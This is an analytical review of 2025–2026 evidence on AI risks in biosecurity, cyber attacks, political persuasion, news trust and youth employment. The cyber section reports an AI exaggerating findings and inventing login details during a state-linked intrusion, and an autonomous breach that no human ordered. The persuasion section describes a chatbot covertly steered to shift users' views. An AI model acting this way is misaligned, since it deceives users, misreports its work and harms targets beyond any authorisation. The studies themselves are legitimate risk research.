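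This null result contrasts with the large gains that Zhang and colleagues found. One possible reason is that one bad step can ruin a whole plan, while a wrong answer to one test question doesn't affect the others. The studies also used different models and participants, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing estimates from such different designs.

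### What developers reported in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published trials of a much newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, with more skilled participants. Biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons had up to 16 hours to write instructions for a demanding virology procedure. Graders checked the instructions for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

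The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average. Their instructions were significantly better than those of six biologists who had only the internet, but none were complete, and even the best contained two fatal errors. Ten biologists with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6 errors. Those with the still older Opus 4.5 did better, averaging 5.6. They had four days instead of three, which may explain the difference, but with groups this small it could also be chance.

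| Study | Participants | AI | Task | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without | Ratio of 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | Problems on a computer | About 17% correct with AI, 5% without | Odds ratio of 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology only | 139 non-experts | Unreleased Amazon model | Written plans | No material uplift | Pass-or-fail rule |
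| Anthropic | 12 biologists with the new model, 6 without AI | Claude Mythos Preview | Written instructions | Significantly better with AI, but none complete | Not given in its summary |

Companies' assessments of later models rely more on judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic thinks the model still can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but holds this view "with some uncertainty".

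OpenAI likewise treats GPT-5.6 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* supports some caution, since on three of four knowledge tests the model beat every earlier model SecureBio had tested. But OpenAI concedes in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. A "High" rating is therefore a reason to add safeguards, but it doesn't measure how many people could succeed in making one.

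A risk rating also depends on what the model is compared with. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the risk from its new model, whose weights are public, as "Limited", meaning that the model makes no material difference compared with similar open models. This is a reasonable way to judge one release, but if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, every one could get the same rating while the total risk kept rising.

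### What no successes in 50 attempts can prove

None of the 12 biologists in Anthropic's trial wrote complete instructions, but the trial was too small to conclude that biologists with this model can't write them.

Suppose that 50 people attempt a task and all fail. If each has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and one person's result doesn't affect another's, then

chance that all 50 fail = (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

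If the true success rate is 1%, all 50 will fail 61% of the time, so the result would be no surprise. At 3%, it will happen 22% of the time. At 10%, it will happen only about once in 200 trials, so a rate that high is hard to believe. By the usual convention, a rate remains plausible if it would produce the observed result at least 5% of the time. The highest such rate is the solution of

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05

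which is 5.8%. A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of attempts, which gives 3 ÷ 50, or 6%.

Fifty tests without a problem might be reassuring for a consumer product but not for a weapon, because if 1,000 people tried and 5% succeeded, there would be 50 successes. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1%, researchers would need about 300 attempts without a success, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. The full calculation for Anthropic's 12 biologists gives a limit of 22%. The true rate could easily be zero, but the trial alone can't establish that.

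### Intent, materials, skilled attackers and newer models

Even a very large trial would measure only what its participants can do, not how many people want to cause a pandemic. Moodie found the same gap in Tucker's method. The risk also doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

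The laboratory trial also supplied the equipment and materials. Obtaining these is one of an attacker's main problems, so the trial may overstate what a novice could achieve at home. However, a real attacker could keep trying for longer than eight weeks.

People with scientific training may be a greater concern than novices. AI seems better at supplying written knowledge than manual skill, so it could do more for a trained biologist who has the skill but lacks knowledge of one speciality. The trials above did not test such people in a laboratory. The review on biosecurity adds that states may gain proportionally less because they start with more, but that even a small improvement could matter given their specialists and advanced equipment. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can now run some design work themselves, which lets experts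 try far more designs.

There is already some evidence that skilled people use AI for worrying research. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September, in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. Some of the scientists belonged to state-backed research groups, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). These cases don't prove that anyone intended to build a weapon, because so much of biology is dual-use, but they show why a trial with undergraduates can't settle the question.

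Finally, the results go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published results for models from the previous summer, and developers have released several generations since. A finding that AI gave little help may stop being true as soon as a better model appears, while a finding that it helped a great deal is likely to hold for longer, unless safeguards improve.

### Cyber tests and documented attacks

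Cyber tests can resemble real attacks much more closely than biological tests can, because a researcher can set up a working computer system and let a model carry out the attack itself. However, most of these tests measure what the model can do alone, so they don't show how much it helps a human hacker.

Results on cyber tests rose sharply in 2026. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the company's published cyber tests, including one on the Firefox browser. OpenAI (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, this roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal.

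Test systems often lack the staff who would notice an intruder on a real network, but attacks outside the laboratory show that the tests are still relevant. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, but people had to check it because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details. No human ordered the Hugging Face breach eight months later.

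Bengio and colleagues also find growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyber operations. Much of this evidence comes from AI companies' own analyses, which can cover misuse on their servers but not what people do with downloaded models. Undetected attacks aren't recorded either. The known cases therefore show that such attacks happen, but not how common they are.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

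Attackers and software owners can use the same skills to find flaws, which the owners can then fix. Developers have tried to give defenders a head start. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first, then extend them for defensive use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement: the public gets a version with strong safeguards, and approved organisations can apply for one with fewer. The security issues that Anthropic fixed during its training delay suggest that defenders have much to gain.

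After finding a flaw, though, defenders still have to write and install a fix. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install a security update, and attackers need 60 days to work out from the update how to exploit the flaw it repairs. The company is protected 30 days before the attackers are ready. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 29 days, even if AI also helped the software's maker write the update faster.

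No controlled study has yet shown whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall, and this probably differs between organisations. A large software company that gets early access to the best models and can update its products quickly may well become safer. A small hospital with old equipment and no security team is more likely to become less safe, because AI makes it easier to attack and its staff still have to install updates themselves.

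## Experiments and surveys on persuasion and social trust

Researchers can study persuasion directly, because it is legal to change a volunteer's mind about a policy. They ask people for their opinions, randomly assign them to talk with an AI or a person, and then ask for their opinions again. These experiments measure the effect of a single conversation on a person well, but it is much harder to measure how millions of conversations affect a society.

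### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

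The human persuaders had every reason to try hard. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000. AI moved people by about 13 points more than the control chat did, and every group of humans moved them less:

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
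| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points (in a later experiment) |

The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it said more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. With those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

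In the fourth experiment, AI competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations.

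In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading AI models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. People's choice of candidate may be harder to influence than their opinions on policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in which six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters only 3.9 points towards her.

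### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these participants had agreed to take part in a persuasive conversation. A company that wanted to sway its users would probably be less open about it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot to test a less overt method on 3,160 registered voters from three US states.

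Participants first used the chatbot for four weeks to get to know it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

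Velez and colleagues measured opinion with three questions and reported the change in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. They also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words per conversation that raised it | 212 words |
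| Change in opinion | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in the imaginary vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% interval for the vote | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect on the vote could easily be zero, while its effect on the three questions was only just statistically significant.

The difference is large partly because many people never received the covert message. The chatbot brought up basic income in 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks it had reached a third of the group, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to give it more chances to raise the subject. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered it.

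But this explains only part of the difference. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who heard it, still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is probably a weak argument. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as others, but their opinions did not change more.

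Timing probably matters too. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but participants might have heard the covert argument weeks before their opinions were measured. In a separate test on opinions of social media, the effect of a directed conversation fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 within three weeks. If the 21-point shift faded as much as the shifts in Hackenburg's follow-up, about 3 points would remain after several months. The figures of 1 and 21 therefore exaggerate the lasting difference between the two methods.

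Covert persuasion also had a commercial drawback, because it made participants slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it. A determined company might still persuade people more effectively than this experiment did, for instance by training a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to. But the researchers chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, advantages that a real chatbot might lack.

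### Correcting false beliefs

The same persuasive ability can also do good. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can respond to the particular evidence that a believer finds convincing.

However, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) finds that such conversations build no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones, so people who give up one false belief may be just as likely to accept the next. A 2026 study cited by Hackenburg and colleagues shows that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories. Whether these conversations leave people better informed therefore depends largely on what the AI's owner or user tells it to argue.

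### Testing the liar's dividend

AI can also affect people who never talk to it, if the existence of fakes makes it easier to deny genuine evidence. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, tested this in five experiments with over 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real case of a politician saying something offensive. Some then read a made-up statement in which the politician dismissed the story as fake.

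When used against written reports, the lie raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations, and in the first experiment it cut the share of people who opposed the politician from 44% to about 33%. It mostly failed against video, with a clear benefit in only one of four comparisons.

Even the result for written reports may have little to do with modern technology. In one of the experiments, some politicians denied the story without mentioning misinformation. Claiming that the story was fake worked slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the "dividend" may therefore be the ordinary benefit of denying a story, which politicians did long before AI.

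The result for video is reassuring but old. The last of these experiments took place in November 2022, when few people had seen a convincing AI-made video. Fakes have improved greatly since then, so researchers need to repeat the test.

Warnings about fakes can cause a similar problem. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found that telling people about deepfakes made them more likely to think real videos were fake, but no better at spotting manipulated ones. Labels may do less damage. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made readers think an article was less accurate but otherwise had limited effects.

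A more careful warning about misinformation can avoid making people distrust true claims. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 749 American adults that taught people common misinformation tactics, such as appeals to fear, and reminded some of them that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false. Belief in true claims stayed the same. The full briefing helped people judge claims on unfamiliar topics, but its average benefit across all claims was not statistically significant.

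### Trust surveys and a newspaper experiment

The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports that 37% of people trust the news. The figure comes from the Reuters Institute's 15th annual survey, which covered almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories. Trust fell in 29 of the 48, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru.

Trust was already low before most people had used AI, so AI may not be the reason it is low now. In the control groups that Schiff and colleagues surveyed in 2021 and 2022, only 23% to 33% of people trusted the media. Political division and social media could both have lowered trust before AI became common, and both are still present.

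Suppose trust in a country fell by one point a year for ten years before AI-made content became common, and by three points in the three years afterwards. If the decline would have continued without AI-made content, AI had no effect. If it would otherwise have leveled off, AI could be responsible for all three points. The survey results would be the same in both cases.

Comparing countries would help only if researchers could measure how much AI-made content people in each country see. They would also have to rule out the reverse explanation, that people who already distrust the news spend more time on sites full of fake content.

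*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment run with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. In early 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two quizzes. One asked them to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones, and those who took it got only 28% of the answers right. The other asked where real pictures had been taken.

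The AI quiz made readers much more worried about misinformation and slightly lowered their trust in every news outlet and platform in the survey, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Yet they visited its website 2.5% more often over the next three days, and after five months about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. People who learn that they can't spot fakes may value a newspaper that checks pictures for them, even if they trust it a little less.

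This supports the view that a source's reputation can partly replace seeing something for oneself. But 94% of these readers already subscribed to the newspaper, and nearly all of them trusted it highly. The experiment therefore can't show what happens to people who have no news source they trust. It also didn't show readers false stories, so it measured the effect of knowing about fakes rather than of being deceived by them.

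### AI fakes in elections

Documented political uses of AI fakes are now common. *CivicBench* (2026), a study of how to detect AI-made political video, cites news reports of a fake video of Moldova's president in 2023 and of fakes aimed at Ireland's presidential election in 2025. In Indonesia's 2024 campaign, a video used AI to recreate the former dictator Suharto. Since he had been dead for years, the video could influence voters without anyone believing it was real.

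These reports show that people try to influence elections with AI, but not how many votes changed, because nobody can rerun an election without the AI fakes. Experiments suggest that a single fake often has little effect. In tests from 2020, political deepfakes were no more deceptive than other fake news, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Partisans were also more likely to dismiss genuine footage as fake when it made their own side look bad. AI-made video was much less convincing then, so a new test might give a different result.

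A deepfake can do harm even when people recognise it as fake. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage faded within a week, but that would be too late if the video appeared the day before a vote.

Politicians have also tried to use the liar's dividend. *CivicBench* cites a report that Donald Trump called a video of items being thrown from the White House AI-made after his team had indicated that it was real. In Sudan, a public figure called Ardol dismissed an authentic recording as AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) finds that most people who commented on his claim rejected it, partly because they thought AI couldn't imitate the recording's inside jokes and local slang. That argument was sensible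 at the time, but it gets weaker as AI improves.

Doubt about a video can be dangerous even when no one has proven the video fake. In the most serious case, Schiff and colleagues note, a video appeared to show Gabon's president in good health, and a claim that it was a deepfake helped to provoke an attempted military coup.

### From one conversation to an electorate

For persuasion to affect society, people must receive a message as well as accept it, a distinction that Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) use in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. As a rough guide,

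change in the vote = share of voters in the group × average effect on that group

If 2% of voters had an open conversation that moved them by 21 points, the overall vote would change by about 0.4 points. If half of all voters used a chatbot that covertly moved them by 1 point, it would change by 0.5 points. A weak method that reaches many people can have as much effect as a strong one that reaches few. Either could decide a very close election. However, both estimates use effects from an issue chosen because opinions on it should be easy to change, and the 1-point effect may not exist.

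AI's reach in political persuasion is limited because people seldom discuss politics with it. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterms, concerned elections or voting. This is a share of conversations, not people. At that rate, someone who has 200 conversations during a campaign would have one about the election on average, but most such conversations probably involve people who already follow politics closely and are hard to persuade.

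Tests of how persuasive a model is in a set conversation can't measure this, so a developer needs more than these tests to assess "harmful manipulation" under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI has a reasonable case for monitoring manipulation after release, provided that it also tests for it beforehand.

Repeated exposure could offset the fading, since many people use a chatbot every day for years. Nobody has yet tested this properly. In the covert experiment, weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing, but most participants had heard the argument at most twice.

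Opponents can also argue back, so if two campaigns have equally good AI, much of their persuasion may cancel out. People can also attack the chatbot's credibility. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when a short message had told participants that it was biased against their side. Such warnings are a useful defence against manipulation, but in this study they made misconceptions harder to correct.

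Neither defence works as well against the company that runs the chatbot. A campaign has to compete for voters' attention, whereas the company already has it and can decide which positions its chatbot promotes. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, and people noticed because it did so clumsily, in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

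A subtler change would be harder to notice, but it would still have to appear in the chatbot's answers. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly ask chatbots the same questions and look for political shifts. This should work well for answers that everyone receives, but would work less well if a chatbot adapted its arguments to what it remembered about each user, because an auditor's account would not have the same history.

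## Employment data on labour dislocation

Researchers can't randomly assign AI to half of an economy the way they can randomly assign people to talk with a chatbot. To estimate AI's effect on jobs, they compare occupations in which AI can do much of the work with occupations in which it can do little, then try to rule out other reasons the two groups might have diverged.

### Exposure scores and payroll records

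An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could affect. Like the task model of automation, it treats a job as a bundle of tasks. Raters judge which tasks on a standard list for that occupation AI could do or speed up. Software developers, for example, score high, while home health aides score low.

Such scores measure what AI might do, including tasks that no employer has given it yet. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, prefer records of what people ask Claude to do, which Anthropic publishes as its Economic Index. The index also separates automation, in which a user hands over a whole task, from augmentation, in which the user and the AI work on it together. However, it covers only Anthropic's users.

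*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), is the best-known study. It matches exposure scores to monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results every month, covers 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It ranks more than 730 occupations by exposure and divides them into five groups with equal numbers of occupations. The two most exposed groups contain 66% of the workers in the sample, so most people in it count as exposed.

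The sample includes only firms with five years of ADP records. It leaves out start-ups and firms that have closed, and AI may well have affected jobs in both groups.

### A difference-in-differences example

The standard method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. In an August update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, give figures for workers aged 22 to 25 that make a convenient example. Suppose each group started with 1,000 workers:

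| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups of occupations | 1,000 | 890 | −110 |
| Three least exposed groups | 1,000 | 1,100 | +100 |

The exposed group shrank by 110 workers while the other grew by 100, a difference of 210. If the exposed group had kept pace with the other, it would have 1,100 workers, so it is 19% (210 ÷ 1,100) smaller than it would have been. Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the other group, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs.

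The method assumes that without AI both groups would have changed by the same percentage. If high interest rates alone would have held the exposed group's growth to 2%, the right comparison is between 890 and 1,020, and AI's effect shrinks to 13%. If the group would have lost 110 workers anyway, AI had no effect. The four numbers in the table fit all of these cases, which is why much of the argument is about rival explanations.

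The choice of comparison group can also reverse a conclusion. In July 2026 the dashboard showed that employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen over the past year by 5.4% for young women and 3.1% for young men. In the least exposed fifth, it had fallen by 3.6% for young women and grown by 1.1% for young men. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations was therefore 4.2 percentage points for young men and 1.8 for young women, so AI seems to have hurt young men more. Without the comparison, it would seem to have hurt young women more.

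### The gap among young workers

In the November 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 6% since late 2022, but had risen 6% to 9% for older workers in the same occupations. After removing changes that affected everyone at a firm in a given month, they found that young workers' employment had declined 16% in exposed jobs relative to less exposed ones.

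The 19% gap in the August 2026 update comes from the simpler comparison in the table, which gave 15% in July 2025. It is not directly comparable with the earlier 16%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the estimates with firm controls still point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to how the analysis is set up. The headline figure does not reflect this weakness.

They find no widespread displacement across the economy. This is compatible with a large gap among young people, who made up only 7.4% of the workers in the sample. Even if all of them had been in exposed occupations, an 11% fall in their employment would have cut total employment by 0.8%.

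Two details suggest that AI is at least partly responsible. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment has also fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks, while it has grown among experienced workers whose jobs depend on tacit knowledge. A language model trained on text should have roughly this effect. The laboratory trial with novices also suggested that AI is better at supplying written knowledge than practical skill.

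### Studies that find no clear effect

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment didn't rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. A broader measure, which includes people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed, was nearly two percentage points higher than the standard rate but also showed no significant increase. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear employment signal in October.

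These results conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café has a job, so she doesn't raise the unemployment rate, but she is missing from the analysts' payroll. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022* (Gioino, 2026) describes graduates taking retail and food-service work in this way. A household survey also contains few recent graduates, so it could easily miss a modest change.

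Edlich and Slok studied 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no detectable effect of AI on employment. They did find a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the occupations that used AI most, and a 24.3% decline for service workers. The employment result is unsurprising, since an average over all ages would largely hide a gap among the youngest workers. The wage result is harder to accept, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay. If firms are hiring fewer beginners, who earn less than their colleagues, average pay in exposed occupations should if anything go up.

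### Interest rates, overhiring, tax and outsourcing

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher borrowing costs discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, tested whether this explains the gap among young workers and found that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, the data on interest rates cover broad groups of occupations and don't separate workers by age.

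In the same analysis, the decline becomes significant only in 2024 with firm-level controls, so causes other than AI probably explain at least part of the earlier decline. This delay makes the later figures more believable, because hardly any firm could have reorganised its work around ChatGPT within weeks of its release.

Many companies, especially in technology, cut back after hiring too many people during the pandemic, which does not fully explain the decline in employment among young workers exposed to AI. These workers had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to their peers by November 2022, before the decline. The decline also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

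That last check is also relevant to a change in US tax law. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for domestic research costs, including programmers' pay, over five years. This made programmers more expensive to employ, but the change doesn't explain why young customer service workers also fared badly. Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025, and the gap has widened since.

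Outsourcing is harder to dismiss. Employers whose staff work from home may find that people abroad will do the same jobs for less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap remains after they account for remote work, but Fairlie and Wu find some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was linked to how easily people in an occupation can work remotely. Education may also matter, since the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for it.

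None of these rival explanations accounts for the whole pattern, but together they could account for much of it. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, but nobody can yet estimate the size of the reduction with much confidence.

### Layoffs and people never hired

Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young, because people are taking longer to find new jobs. They are not losing jobs any faster. A firm can shrink without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave.

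A simple formula shows how this works. If conditions stay steady,

unemployment rate = *s* ÷ (*s* + *f*)

Here *s* is the share of workers who become unemployed each month and *f* is the share of unemployed people who find work each month. If *s* is 1% and *f* is 25%, unemployment is 3.8%. If *f* drops to 20%, unemployment rises to 4.8%, although workers are no more likely to become unemployed.

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–19 path, according to *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, published the report in November 2026. "The missing workers aren't being laid off," the researchers write. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000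 since April 2023, so more than half of the missing jobs are ones that employers never created.

The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on the assumption that an old trend would have continued. If an ageing workforce, or anything else unrelated to AI, had slowed white-collar employment growth by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year since 2019, that would account for the whole gap. The researchers name interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors. The Stanford team's checks don't settle the matter, because they concern differences between young workers, while the 1.5 million covers workers of every age.

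Figures on layoffs miss people who were never hired. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9% said AI had helped them to advance. The 3% can't include people whose first job was never created. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem because it uses claims for unemployment insurance, which new graduates with no work history usually can't make.

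Companies' own statements can overstate AI's effect on jobs. Microsoft cut about 3% of its staff in May 2025, and Amazon's chief executive predicted a month later that AI would shrink the company's office workforce. Rohde cites both cases but cautions that they don't prove AI replaced workers one for one. A company that has hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it efficient. Broader surveys show less change than such announcements suggest. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in the next survey only 14% said it had.

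### When job loss becomes a danger to society

Whether widespread job losses endanger a society depends first on their speed, because losing a job is mostly a private misfortune if the worker soon finds another. Since April 2023, white-collar employment has fallen by roughly 17,000 jobs a month, while the rest of the economy has added about 105,000 a month. That leaves plenty of other jobs, even if many of them are worse. If white-collar jobs disappeared ten times as fast, the losses would exceed the gains elsewhere.

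A small national job loss can be severe when it is concentrated in one place or age group. A town that depends on one call centre may not recover when it closes, because shops lose customers and house prices fall too. These local losses are hard to see in national averages, and the studies above provide much more evidence about age than about geography. Job losses concentrated among young people do a different kind of harm, because people who start their careers badly often earn less for years.

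It could also lead, perhaps ten years later, to the shortage of experienced staff that Rohde fears, which no government could fix quickly. Harker (2026), a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, argues in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* that employers were in effect paying beginners to learn. Routine work made that affordable, because a junior who checked documents was useful while she learned to judge them. If AI checks the documents, employers pay for her training without getting useful work from her in the meantime.

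The effect on taxes is still small. Suppose each of the 1.5 million missing jobs would have paid $80,000 a year, with a quarter going in tax. Governments would be losing $30 billion a year, which is well under 1% of federal revenue. The actual loss is smaller because many of these people work elsewhere. A loss ten times as large would matter much more, especially because spending on benefits would also rise.

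Political effects are the hardest to predict. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) quotes Gina Raimondo, the former US commerce secretary who leads RAISE US, warning of unemployment that "could destabilize our country and our democracy". Her group has an interest in the problem it was founded to solve, and its partners include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, but the concern is reasonable. Most British workers had no vote during Engels' pause, when their wages lagged behind output for decades. Workers today can vote, so they have a peaceful way to demand help, but politicians also have a reason to exploit their anger. People who were never hired may be slower to organise than people who lose their jobs at the same employer on the same day.

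Several indicators would show whether the danger was growing:

| Indicator | Latest value | What would be alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Employment gap for exposed workers aged 22–25 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 19% in June 2026, up from 15% in July 2025 | Faster widening |
| The same gap among older workers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab) | Slight signs up to age 34, none beyond | A clear gap among people in their 40s |
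| White-collar jobs compared with the 2005–19 trend (Irwin and Brown) | 1.5 million short in November 2026 | Losses that outpace new jobs elsewhere |
| Entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely (Irwin and Brown) | 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026 | A lasting fall, with no other route into the profession |
| Recent graduates' unemployment (Fairlie and Wu) | No significant relative rise in summer 2026 | A rise well above that of other workers |

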